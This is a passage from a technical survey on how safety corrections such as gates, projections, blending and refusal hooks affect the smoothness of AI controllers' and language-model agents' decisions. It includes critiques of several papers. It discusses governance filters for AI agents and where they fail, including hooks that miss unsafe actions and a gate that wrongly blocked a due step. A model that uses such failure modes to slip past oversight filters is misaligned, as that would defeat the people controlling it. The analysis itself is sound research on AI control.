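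Because the program no longer sets the action directly, it has to look ahead. The left-hand side of the barrier condition becomes a barrier function of its own, which may shrink towards zero but not cross it. Liu and colleagues call this a filtered control barrier function. They treat the limits on the action in the same way, by requiring

−κ(a − a_min) ≤ ȧ ≤ κ(a_max − a).

The action can therefore never change faster than κ(a_max − a_min). With limits of −5 and 5 and κ = 1, that is 10 units per second.

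Like a temporal penalty in training, this rule limits how much a decision changes over time, but not how much decisions differ between similar states. Two ships in the same place and at the same speed may execute very different rudder angles for a while if one starts with its rudder at 20 degrees to port and the other at 20 degrees to starboard.

The safety proof also assumes that some v satisfies both the safety condition and the rate limits at every moment, which may be impossible if an obstacle appears close by while the rudder is on the wrong side. The proof further requires v to be Lipschitz. But v comes from a quadratic program with several constraints, so it could fail to be Lipschitz, as in Robinson's example. The limit on ȧ would still hold, since it follows from the constraints alone, but the safety proof would no longer apply.

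Liu and colleagues simulated a 1,650-kilogram vehicle that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The vehicle started 3 metres from the obstacle's centre at 2 metres per second, and the program calculated a new v every 0.1 seconds. They compared three controllers: the filtered method, an ordinary barrier function, and an ordinary barrier function with a penalty on changes between successive actions.

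With an initial heading of 15 degrees, the filtered method and the ordinary barrier function both brought the vehicle safely to its target, but the version with the penalty reached a point where no action satisfied all constraints. That version succeeded at 30 degrees, but its actions were hardly smoother than without the penalty. The filtered method gave the smoothest steering and driving force. Liu and colleagues show smoothness in plots but don't report a score for it.

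Increasing τ or lowering κ made the actions smoother still. A third parameter sets how quickly the new barrier function may shrink, and raising it made the vehicle pass closer to the obstacle. Liu and colleagues note that engineers usually find such settings by trial and error and that the right values depend on the application. Each program took less than 0.01 seconds on average, so the method's main drawbacks are the tuning and the risk that the rate limits leave no safe action.

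## Corrections that jump: gates, fallbacks and non-convex sets

The governed decision can also jump even when the limits are fixed. This happens when a correction applies different rules to two neighbouring proposals, or when the feasible set has a gap that the decision must cross.

### A gate at its threshold

Suppose the rule is |a| ≤ 1 and the fallback is 0. The gate leaves a proposed action of 1.00 unchanged but replaces 1.01 with 0. Like any hard threshold, the gate has no finite Lipschitz constant.

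A smoother policy doesn't shrink the jump. The policies π(x) = 2x and π(x) = 0.1x reach the threshold at x = 0.5 and x = 10, and in both cases the decision then falls from 1 to 0. If a proposal stays near the threshold, sensor noise makes the decision alternate between roughly 1 and 0, whereas projection would keep it close to 1.

An engineer can still use L_π to find where a jump is possible. An observation error of size ε moves the proposal by at most L_π · ε, so the gate's verdict can't change if the proposal is further than that from the threshold, provided the error doesn't also move the limits. With L_π = 2, no error below 0.05 can push a proposal of 0.9 over the limit. Software could log this margin at every step.

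The jump is as large as the distance from the edge of the feasible set to the fallback. For the one-sided rule a ≤ 1, a fallback of 1 closes the gap, and the gate becomes a projection. With limits on both sides, no single fallback touches both edges. A designer can instead approach the fallback gradually. If the feasible set is convex, P(d) is the Euclidean projection and a₀ a permitted fallback, the correction

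a = w · P(d) + (1 − w) · a₀, with w = max(0, 1 − ‖d − P(d)‖/m),

leaves permitted proposals unchanged and reaches the fallback once a proposal is a distance m outside the set. With m = 0.5, the proposal 1.01 becomes 0.98, and anything from 1.5 upwards becomes 0. The Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + R/m, where R is the largest distance from the fallback to any projected proposal outside the set. That gives 3 in this example, and the true constant is 2. A narrower transition makes the correction stricter and steeper.

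### Two permitted regions with a gap

Suppose an obstacle lies directly ahead, and the ship must steer at least 1 to either side. The feasible set consists of all a ≤ −1 and all a ≥ 1, so it isn't convex. As with the thruster that can run only at full power, projection jumps from −1 to 1 as the proposal rises past 0. At exactly 0, both edges are equally close. Miller's implementation breaks such ties by a fixed rule, which makes the result reproducible but does not remove the jump.

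Any correction for this rule must jump, sometimes return a forbidden action, or change some proposals that the rule permits. Suppose a continuous correction G always returns a permitted action and leaves every permitted proposal unchanged. Then G(−1) = −1 and G(1) = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem G maps some proposal between −1 and 1 to 0, which the rule forbids. More generally, a continuous function maps a connected set, one that is all in one piece, to another connected set. The real line is connected, but G would map it onto the feasible set, which has two pieces.

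The argument also limits the policy. If a continuous policy proposes 1 for some observations and −1 for others, and the observations in between can occur, then it proposes 0 for some of them. A low Lipschitz constant makes this worse, because the policy must then change from 1 to −1 over a wider band of observations.

A connected feasible set can also force a correction to jump if the set has a hole. Suppose the combined thrust of a forward and a sideways thruster can point in any direction but must have a magnitude of at least 1. The feasible thrusts form a connected set with a hole around zero. The no-retraction theorem from topology implies that no continuous correction can leave every feasible thrust unchanged.

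Other non-convex sets make projection jump but still allow a continuous correction. Suppose two engines each have settings from 0 to 2, and at most one of them may run above 1. The proposals (1.5, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.5) break the rule, and projection moves them to (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), which are 0.71 apart. Shrinking each proposal towards the anchor (0.5, 0.5) until it is permitted gives about (1.005, 1) and (1, 1.005). This correction is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of about 3.2, and leaves every permitted proposal unchanged. Shrinking works here because the straight line from the anchor to any permitted setting stays within the permitted set.

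### Reach

Projection onto a non-convex set can still behave well for proposals close to the set. How close they must be is measured by the set's reach, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959. The reach of a closed set is the largest r for which every point less than r away from the set has exactly one closest point in it. A convex set has infinite reach. The set of actions the steering rule permits has a reach of 1, because the only proposal with two closest permitted actions is 0, which is at a distance of 1 from both.

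For proposals within a distance δ < r of the set, projection has a Lipschitz constant of at most

r/(r − δ).

The proof follows the one for convex sets with one change. Let p be the projection of d. A ball of radius r that touches the set at p, on the side where d lies, has no feasible action in its interior. Working out the distance from the ball's centre to any feasible c gives

(d − p) · (c − p) ≤ (δ/2r) · ‖c − p‖².

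In the convex case, the right-hand side was 0. Adding the inequalities for two proposals, as before, gives

(1 − δ/r) · ‖p₁ − p₂‖² ≤ (d₁ − d₂) · (p₁ − p₂) ≤ ‖d₁ − d₂‖ · ‖p₁ − p₂‖,

and dividing by ‖p₁ − p₂‖ gives the constant. The steering rule shows that it can't be lower in general. At δ = 0.5, the proposals 0.5 and −0.5 become 1 and −1, which doubles their difference, and r/(r − δ) is 2. At δ = 0.9, the factor is 10.

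If a policy has L_π = 2 and its proposals never lie more than 0.2 outside a fixed set of reach 1, the governed decision has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.5. An engineer can check the 0.2 limit from the decision drift in the logs. As the drift approaches the reach, the bound grows without limit.

Many practical sets have a reach of zero. In the two-engine example, the proposal (1 + t, 1 + t) has two closest permitted settings, however small t is. Requiring settings to stay at least 0.1 away from the forbidden combinations would round off this inward corner and give the set a reach of 0.1, but would also ban some settings that the original rule permits.

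### Choosing a side and remembering it

A designer can remove the gap by allowing only one side. For example, the international rules require two power-driven ships that meet head-on to both turn to starboard. The feasible set is then a ≥ 1, which is convex, so projection onto it is nonexpansive. But the correction now changes every proposed port turn, even one that would have been safe.

Hysteresis keeps both sides available but makes switching harder. Suppose the correction step stores the last side used, switches from starboard to port only when the proposal falls below −0.5, and switches back only when the proposal rises above 0.5. For the proposals 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, plain projection executes 1, −1 and 1, while a correction that starts on the starboard side executes 1 every time. A proposal of −1.2 still goes through unchanged because it triggers the switch. But the drift can be larger,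 since a proposal of −0.3 becomes 1 instead of −1, which increases the drift from 0.7 to 1.3.

The same idea works for a gate. If the gate switches to the fallback above 1 and switches back only below 0.9, a proposal that moves back and forth between 0.99 and 1.01 leaves the system in the fallback instead of repeatedly turning the fallback on and off. Hysteresis reduces how often the output jumps, but not the size of each jump.

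Remembering the side also means that the proposal and the physical state alone no longer determine the decision. With the same proposal of 0, one ship executes 1 and another executes −1 if they chose different sides earlier. Between switches, the bound L_π holds for each remembered side. But a small sensor error when a ship first chooses can send it to the other side, and the memory preserves that difference after the error has gone.

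Miller's definition of CAIS permits such a memory, because the state may contain internal variables of the governance software. An audit record must then include the remembered side, or nobody can reconstruct the decision. Jumps make exact reconstruction harder with or without a memory. Miller accepts small numerical deviations when a run is repeated on other hardware, provided that the executed actions stay the same. But if a proposal lies on a gate's threshold, a rounding difference in the twelfth decimal place can change the executed action from 1 to 0.

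A different approach replaces the either-or rule with conditions that must all hold at once. In *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets*, Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2024) study safe regions made up of several overlapping parts, any of which the system may be in. The usual filter enforces only the condition for the part the system is currently in, and this condition can change abruptly when the system crosses into another part. According to Alyaseen and colleagues, earlier controllers for either-or rules are generally discontinuous. This filter can also be unsafe if the system's dynamics jump, as they do with dry friction.

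Their filter includes the conditions for all parts at every moment but relaxes those that don't currently apply, so the system can still move from one part to another. The resulting quadratic program has a solution that is continuous wherever the dynamics are, though it isn't guaranteed to be Lipschitz. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because, in each state, the program selects from a convex set of actions, which may exclude some that the either-or rule would permit.

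### Empty sets and imperfect solvers

Switching to a fallback when the feasible set is empty can also cause a jump. Under the earlier rule s · a ≥ 0.1, with a rudder limit of 2, the set is empty below a speed of 0.05. If the fallback is 0, the decision drops from 2 to 0 as the speed falls below that threshold.

A fallback of 2 would remove this jump. It is also the action that violates the rule least, and such an action is often close to those chosen just before the set became empty. But a designer may have good reasons to prefer stopping to a maximum turn.

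A penalty can replace the switch altogether. If the policy always proposes 0, the software could minimise

a² + 1,000 · max(0, 0.1 − s · a)².

The solution is a = 100s/(1 + 1,000s²), which has a Lipschitz constant of 100 over all speeds and never exceeds 1.6. However, the ship always falls slightly short of the rule. At a speed of 0.1, it executes 0.91 instead of the required 1. A larger penalty weight brings the decision closer to the rule but raises the Lipschitz constant in proportion.

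Numerical solvers can also cause jumps. If the software uses the fallback whenever the solver runs out of time, the decision depends on how long the calculation took. Small solver errors can cause a jump too, because the projection of a forbidden proposal lies on the edge of the set. A solver might return 1.0000001 for a limit of 1. A strict check would then reject this action, and the software would execute 0 instead. Projecting onto a slightly smaller set, such as |a| ≤ 0.999999, leaves room for the error.

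The earlier limit of 2η on the effect of solver error fails for a non-convex set if the solver searches only near its starting point. The solver may find the closest action on one side of an obstacle while a closer one exists on the other, so a different starting point can move the decision to the other side.

### Blending with a reference

A gate gives the policy either full control or none. Financial institutions and other organisations may want intermediate levels, and Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a weighted average of an AI system's recommendation and one from an independently validated reference process. In the notation used here,

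a = α · d + (1 − α) · a_ref,

where α lies between 0 and 1. If both recommendations belong to a convex feasible set, so does the average. The ship with an obstacle ahead shows why convexity matters: if the policy proposes 1 and the reference −1, an α of 0.5 sends it straight ahead.

With α fixed, the blend has a Lipschitz constant of at most

α · L_π + (1 − α) · L_ref,

where L_ref is the reference's constant. For L_π = 2, a constant reference and α = 0.25, the bound is 0.5.

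Dixon's method doesn't keep α fixed. At each step, it selects one of a finite number of levels by estimating which will bring the most long-term value after penalties for risk and for departing from the reference. When the level changes from α₁ to α₂, the decision moves by

|α₁ − α₂| · ‖d − a_ref‖,

even if neither recommendation has changed. If the policy proposes 20 degrees of rudder and the reference 0, a change from 0.25 to 0.75 moves the rudder from 5 to 15 degrees. The jump is small when the recommendations nearly agree, and large when they differ most.

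A tiny change in the evidence can trigger such a jump when two levels are almost equally valuable. Dixon suggests breaking exact ties in favour of less delegation, which determines the level chosen at a tie but doesn't remove the jump. He also proves, under certain assumptions, that α never rises when his measure of risk rises, but this doesn't limit the size of a change. Part of the risk measure compares the current beliefs about the environment with the previous ones, so the level also depends on history.

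Dixon leaves continuous levels for future work. Continuous levels would remove the jumps only if α changed gradually with the observation. If α changes by at most L_α per unit change in the observation, and the recommendations never differ by more than D, the blend's Lipschitz constant rises by up to L_α · D.

In a test on historical market data, Dixon degraded the AI system's evidence and then restored it step by step. The average weight on the AI rose almost linearly from 0.262 to 0.761. An average over many decisions can rise steadily while each decision jumps between levels, so this result is weak evidence of how sensitive a single decision is. When he varied only the AI's reported confidence, the weight didn't change.

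A fixed α would avoid the jumps, but in Dixon's simulations it came last of six methods when he averaged their ranks for investment performance and for his measure of governance. His adaptive method came first. The governance measure includes a penalty for switching, but he doesn't report how far the executed decisions moved at each change of level.

### The CAIS experiments

Miller compared gating and projection in a simulation of several interacting agents. The constraints included collision avoidance, exclusion zones, limits on each agent's controls and minimum distances between agents. The table gives averages over 30 runs for each configuration, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The violation rate is the share of time steps in which the executed action broke at least one hard constraint.

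| Correction | Violation rate | Mean decision drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 |
| Gating | 0.033 (0.000–0.100) | 10.37 (9.34–11.37) |
| Projection | 0.832 (0.815–0.847) | 12.74 (11.61–13.77) |

Without a correction, the agents broke a constraint at every step of every run. Projection lowered the rate in every run but still left violations in about five steps out of six. Miller nevertheless states in the abstract that projection "consistently outperforms approval-only strategies". In the discussion, he describes a trade-off between safety and intervention, with projection as the intermediate option. But gating had both fewer violations and less drift than projection, so these figures show no trade-off between the two corrections. Projection might have produced smoother actions, but Miller reports no measure of smoothness for these runs.

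Under gating, nearly all the violations occurred in a single run, which the average obscures. The standard deviation of 0.1826 and the test statistics that Miller reports fit only a distribution with a violation at every step in one run and practically none in the other 29. In that one run, either the fallback itself must have been forbidden or the check must have failed. A designer would need to know which, because a fallback that fails throughout an encounter is a different problem from an occasional lapse.

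Gating may also have succeeded by replacing most of the policy's actions. If the agents proposed forbidden actions as often under gating as they did without a correction, the gate would have executed the fallback at nearly every step. Miller doesn't report how often the gate used the fallback.

Miller attributes the violations under projection to approximate solvers, constraints that link several agents, and feasible sets that may not be convex. Rounding could also have contributed, because repaired actions lie on the edge of the feasible set, where even a tiny excess counts as a violation. Miller planned to measure how severe the violations were but reports only how often they occurred, so the 83% could consist of anything from negligible excesses to near collisions. He suggests combining projection with a fallback for cases where the repair fails, which would improve compliance but bring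 back the gate's jump.

Exact projection picks the closest permitted action, so for the same proposal in the same state it can't drift more than any other correction that returns a permitted action. Projection still drifted more than the gate, but the two corrections didn't face the same proposals because each run followed its own course. Suppose a policy proposes 3 + s, the limit is 1, the fallback is 0 and each action adds to the state, so s' = s + a. Starting from s = 0, gating executes 0 every time, the state never changes, and the drift is 3 at each step. Projection executes 1 every time, so the state and the proposal keep growing, and the drift is 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the first four steps. Projection's average drift over those steps is 3.5, compared with 3 for the gate.

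An inexact solver is another possible cause, since it can return an action that is neither permitted nor closest, at any distance from the proposal. Miller says only that small corrections at each step needn't add up to a small total. Applying both corrections to the same recorded states and proposals would separate the explanations. If projection still drifted more, the cause would be the solver or a mismatch between the distance it minimises and the distance used to measure drift.

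None of this tests whether the policy's Lipschitz constant limits changes in the governed decision, as Miller claims in his drift theorem. He reports no value or estimate of L_π. He also planned to add noise and adversarial errors to the observations and measure how far the resulting trajectories diverged, but the paper gives no results from these tests. His conclusion that the corrections caused no instability rests mainly on the drift staying bounded, which happens under any correction if the available actions are bounded.

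A separate experiment used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging their data. After 20 rounds of training, Miller measured the executed actions in a fixed set of test states. The actions had an average variance across rounds of 0.0123 and a mean drift of 0.033, and none broke a constraint. He concludes that governance stabilises the actions while the model's parameters keep changing.

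The paper gives no variance for the same models without governance, so the low variance could be due to the models alone. The models' norm fell from 0.341 to about 0.011 during training. If this is the length of the vector of all weights, a network with two linear layers would have an L_π of at most 0.00006 by the end. Such a policy would propose almost the same action whatever it observes, so a correction would have little to stabilise.

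Miller trained the models without governance and switched it on only for the evaluation, so it could not have affected convergence. The falling norm therefore isn't evidence that governance leaves training undisturbed either. To measure the contribution of governance, he could have compared the variance of the proposals with that of the executed actions, using the same models and test states. Exact projection onto a fixed convex set cannot increase this variance, so the open question is how much the projection would have reduced it.

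## Discrete choices and language-model agents

Rudder angles are numbers, so two proposals can be close together. Many policies instead choose from a list of options, such as port, starboard or stop. In a language-model agent, the model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software turns that text into actions such as tool calls, file changes or commands.

A choice from a list can't change gradually. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier's output jumps wherever the winning option changes, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer is Lipschitz continuous. A Lipschitz bound can still apply to the probabilities with which a policy picks each option. It limits how much the probability distribution changes when the input changes, and defining it requires a distance between distributions.

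### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

If a policy chooses port, starboard and stop with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one case and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in another, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of options.

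Total variation does not account for how different the options are. Moving a probability of 0.1 from 20 degrees of port rudder to 21 degrees of port rudder counts the same as moving it to 20 degrees of starboard rudder.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance, accounts for this. It is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the same example, the distance is 0.1 degrees for the first move and 4 degrees for the second. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) uses it to define Lipschitz continuity for policies that choose at random. For a policy that always proposes the same action for the same observation, this definition reduces to the ordinary one.

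The Wasserstein distance does not account for thresholds. If a policy always proposes 20 degrees for one observation and 20.1 for another, the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is only 0.1 degrees, but the probability of exceeding a 20-degree limit rises from 0 to 1. The total variation distance is also 1. To use the Wasserstein distance, the designer must also decide how far apart the options are, which is hard for tool calls such as "save draft" and "send email". If every pair of different options is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

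Neither distance measures how much the policy's choices vary when the input stays the same. A policy that chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, whatever it observes, has a Lipschitz constant of 0 under both distances, yet two runs on the same input differ half the time.

A bound on the change in each next-token distribution gives only a looser bound on the change in the distribution over whole texts. If every next-token distribution changes by at most 0.01 in total variation, the distribution over 100-token texts can change by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Total variation also treats two texts that differ only by a comma as entirely different outcomes.

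### Temperature and ties

The network's last layer usually gives each option i a score zᵢ. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ determines how strongly a softmax policy favours the highest score. The Jacobian of softmax with respect to the scores is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/τ, where p is the vector of output probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1/2 at τ = 1, correcting an earlier value of 1. At other temperatures the constant is therefore at most 1/(2τ). If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of L, its probabilities have a constant of at most L/(2τ).

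Similarly, if no score changes by more than ε, total variation is at most ε/(2τ), however many options there are. Suppose two options have scores of 1 and 0.9, and a small change in the observation swaps them.

| Temperature | Probability of the first option, before and after | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 0.9999 |

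As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the sensitivity near a tie grows without limit. A policy that always picks the top option is discontinuous at the tie. Raising the temperature lowers the sensitivity, but only by making the choice more random. At τ = 100, the policy in the example would choose either option with almost equal probability.

For a policy that always picks the top option, the Lipschitz constant of the scores still shows where the choice is safe from small errors. If the top score leads by m, no change in the observation smaller than

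m / (√2 · L)

can alter the choice, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. The factor √2 allows for the top score falling while the runner-up rises. With L = 2 and a lead of 0.5, the choice is safe from any error below 0.177. As Brau and colleagues note, calculating this takes only one run of the network once L is known, but the result shows only that the choice is stable, not that it is right.

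### Refusing or choosing again

When rules forbid some of the options, the correction step can output no action whenever the policy picks a forbidden one. It can also renormalise, which means dividing the probability among the permitted options in proportion to their original shares. Drawing again until a permitted option comes up has the same effect as renormalising.

Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, define governance for coding agents in the first way. Software checks called hooks inspect each proposed action, given the history of actions and observations. If no hook blocks the action, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the agent executes nothing and records a refusal. The probability of a refusal is therefore the total probability of the blocked actions.

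With the same hooks and history, this correction never increases total variation. The permitted options keep their probabilities, so their differences stay the same. The refusal probability changes by the sum of the changes in the blocked probabilities, and the absolute value of that sum is at most the sum of their absolute values. This result follows directly from Dinu and Zeba's definition, though they don't state it.

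Renormalising can greatly increase total variation. Suppose the third of three options is forbidden and the model's probabilities are (0.01, 0, 0.99) in one case and (0, 0.01, 0.99) in the other. The total variation is 0.01, and it stays 0.01 if the system replaces the third option with a refusal. If the system renormalises instead, it always picks the first option in one case and the second in the other, so the total variation is 1.

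In general, renormalising multiplies total variation by at most 1/q, where q is the larger of the two permitted probabilities. If the permitted options always have a combined probability of at least 0.5, total variation at most doubles. An engineer could log the blocked probability and watch for cases where it is close to 1. Refusal has a practical drawback in those cases, because in the example the agent would do nothing 99% of the time.

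An agent that tries again after each refusal may lose the benefit. If its probabilities stay the same, it eventually executes a permitted option, chosen according to the renormalised probabilities. In Cortex, refusals become part of the history, so the model may change its next proposal.

The guarantee for refusal covers only comparisons between two models or two temperatures at the same history, or between two inputs that the hooks treat alike. If the model gives an action a probability of 0.6 after each of two histories and the hooks block it after only one, the governed distributions differ by 0.6. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the Wasserstein distance. If the rules permit 20 degrees of rudder and forbid 20.1, refusal leads to very different outcomes for these two nearby proposals, as gating does.

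Dinu and Zeba prove that their filter is idempotent, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A filter can be idempotent even if its hooks miss every dangerous action. They assume that the software checks every relevant effect before execution, that nothing changes between the check and the action, and that at least one hook blocks each unsafe action in the specified class. Under these assumptions, no unsafe action in that class is executed, but a real system may not meet them. They also caution that idempotence does not show how often the hooks block harmless actions.

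The model's probabilities depend on the whole history. Zhong and Zhu (2026) show in *AI Harness* why a summary of the current situation may not be enough. An agent with the same files and tools may make different proposals depending on what happened earlier. If a safety analysis merges these histories, it may find no response that is safe for all of them, even though each has a safe one. For a Lipschitz bound, the observation x must likewise include everything the model reads, which is often thousands of tokens.

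### Why attention has no global constant

Language models represent each token as a vector, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a transformer, a network built around self-attention. For each token, self-attention calculates a weighted average over the tokens in the text. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of the current token's "query" vector with each token's "key" vector, divides by the square root of the number of components in each vector, and applies a softmax to the results.

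Since both vectors depend on the input, the scores contain products of inputs, and large inputs have the same effect as a low temperature. Suppose each token is a single number, all weights in the layer are 1, and the tokens are t, R and −R. Near t = 0, the output for the first token has a slope of

(2R² + 1)/3.

The slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. No single constant covers all values of R.

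If the inputs are bounded, a finite Lipschitz constant exists. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because a real model has a finite set of possible inputs. But the constant may be very large. Luo and colleagues give a bound for one attention layer that grows with the square of the largest token norm and the square root of the number of tokens. If the weight matrices contribute a factor of 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens of norm 1, and about 35,000 for 10,000 tokens of norm 10.

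Other parts of a transformer can be very sensitive. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its components, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the components become equal. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance, which keeps the sensitivity finite. With a constant of 0.00001, the layer can still magnify a difference about 316 times.

Several designs change the attention formula. One replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between the query and the key. According to Luo and colleagues, this design's Lipschitz bound no longer depends on the size of the inputs, though it still grows with the length of the text. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the current token, provided all tokens lie in a bounded region. It treats the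 surrounding text as a distribution of token vectors and proves a second bound, whose constant may differ from 1, for changes in that distribution under the Wasserstein distance.

### Training transformers with a fixed bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the number of components in the query and key vectors instead of its square root. They replaced ordinary skip connections, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block, with a weighted average of each block's input and output. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

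A small model trained on Shakespeare's works had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 39.4% |
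| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model matched the baseline's accuracy after training on four times as much text, but its Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee. The bound is probably far too high, like the product of layer norms in a deep network. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work.

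Even the bound of 10 limits only the root-mean-square change over all scores, and a language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a root-mean-square change of 1 allows a single score to change by up to 224, which is enough to reverse the model's choice.

These models are tiny by current standards. For transformers in actual use, *BlockCert* (2025) reports that its method can't prove a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every block over the full input space, so its guarantee for a whole model assumes the Lipschitz property.

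### Same meaning, different words

A Lipschitz bound on a transformer limits how much its output changes when the embeddings change, but users change words, and two prompts with the same meaning can have very different embeddings. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change at any position. Replacing "sail" with "stay" can therefore count as much as rephrasing the whole instruction. Adding "please" at the start moves every later word by one position, so the comparison pairs each word with its neighbor.

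Edit distance compares texts directly, by counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method that trains text classifiers to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this distance. This bound helps against typing errors, but edit distance doesn't capture meaning. "Do not sail" and "Do now sail" are one edit apart, whereas "Stay in port" and "Do not leave the harbour" are many edits apart. An agent should respond very differently to the two instructions in the first pair and identically to those in the second, so a low constant under edit distance would be undesirable.

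If distance were based on meaning, the distance between paraphrases would be zero. No finite Lipschitz constant would then exist if an agent's responses to two paraphrases differed at all. Nobody has an exact measure of meaning, so researchers test how agents respond to different wordings.

### How wording changes an agent's actions

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measures how often a model calls a tool in graph and molecule tasks under different wordings of the same prompt. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest call rates. In the second and fourth columns, every wording ends with the same sentence instead of its own instruction about the output format.

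| Model | Graphs, original | Graphs, same ending | Molecules, original | Molecules, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Llama 8B | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Calling the tool is an event, so the difference in call rates between two wordings also estimates a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model's output distributions under those wordings. For Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of the four models, one wording led to a tool call almost every time and another almost never. Giving every wording the same ending removed this difference, so the format instruction was responsible for it. Results from the other models show that wording can matter without that instruction. The tool's description also affected call rates. On graphs, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%,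 92% and 77% of episodes under three versions of the description.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a pilot test of closer paraphrases, such as "No task has been assigned to you" and "There is currently no task for you to complete". It covered two models and two rewordings of each of two prompts, with 80 runs in total. In one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with the other. The percentages are uncertain because there were only ten runs on average per model and rewording, but a change from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be chance.

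The consistency of an agent's answers also depends on the kind of change made to the input. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten language models on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. It compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes in presentation, such as reordering or formatting, matched by how severely they altered the text. Paraphrases and synonyms made answers inconsistent 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes did. A Lipschitz bound sets the same limit for all changes of equal size, so it can't express this difference. The study measured final answers, and individual actions along the way may have varied more or less.

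A correction step that reads text can also be sensitive to wording. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests agents that carry out a series of steps on request. In some versions, a gate compares each request with a record of completed steps and blocks those it classifies as finished or premature. Switching among three familiar phrasings barely changed the success rate, which went from 0.97 to 0.98 with the gate. When another language model rewrote the requests, success fell in both versions with a gate but not in the two that only gave the agent the record as text. The gate sometimes misidentified a request and blocked a step that was still due, and the agent followed the block and skipped the step.

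## From one decision to a whole trajectory

In a closed loop, a small change in one governed decision affects all later ones. Over a thousand steps, that change may die out or move the system far from its original trajectory, and the policy's Lipschitz constant alone doesn't determine which.

### How a difference grows

Suppose two copies of a system start in states s₁ and s₂. The dynamics f have a Lipschitz constant of L_s in the state and L_a in the action. The governed decision has a constant of L_G in the state, which covers the sensors, the policy and the correction step together. After one step,

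‖s₁' − s₂'‖ ≤ L_s · ‖s₁ − s₂‖ + L_a · ‖a₁ − a₂‖ ≤ (L_s + L_a · L_G) · ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

Each further step multiplies the bound by the same factor. If the factor is below 1, any two trajectories approach each other.

For the system s' = 0.8s + 0.3a, L_G = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.95, so a difference shrinks to at most 36% of its initial size in 20 steps. With L_G = 1, the factor is 1.1 and the bound grows to 6.7 times the initial difference in 20 steps, so the test is inconclusive. The policy a = −s has a constant of 1 and gives s' = 0.5s, which halves the state at every step. The policy a = s has the same constant but gives s' = 1.1s, which drives the state away from zero. A Lipschitz constant measures the size of a response but not its direction, so the factor must cover the worse of the two policies.

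For the same reason, the test can succeed only if L_s is below 1, which means that differences shrink even under a fixed sequence of actions. It can confirm that a policy doesn't destabilise a system that is already stable. In the example, the test succeeds for any L_G below 2/3. But it can never show that a policy stabilises a system that needs active control, such as an inverted pendulum.

If the state has several components, the result also depends on the norm. Suppose a governed system follows p' = 0.5p + 2v and v' = 0.5v. Both components decay to zero, but in the ℓ2 norm a single step can multiply the difference between two states by more than 2. In a norm that weights v ten times as heavily, the factor is 0.61, and the system passes the test. An engineer who gets a factor above 1 may therefore simply have chosen the wrong norm.

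When the test does succeed, it also limits the lasting effect of sensor errors. If the policy observes the state with an error of up to ε, each step adds at most L_a · L_G · ε to the difference, while the older contributions fade. The total never exceeds

L_a · L_G · ε / (1 − L_s − L_a · L_G).

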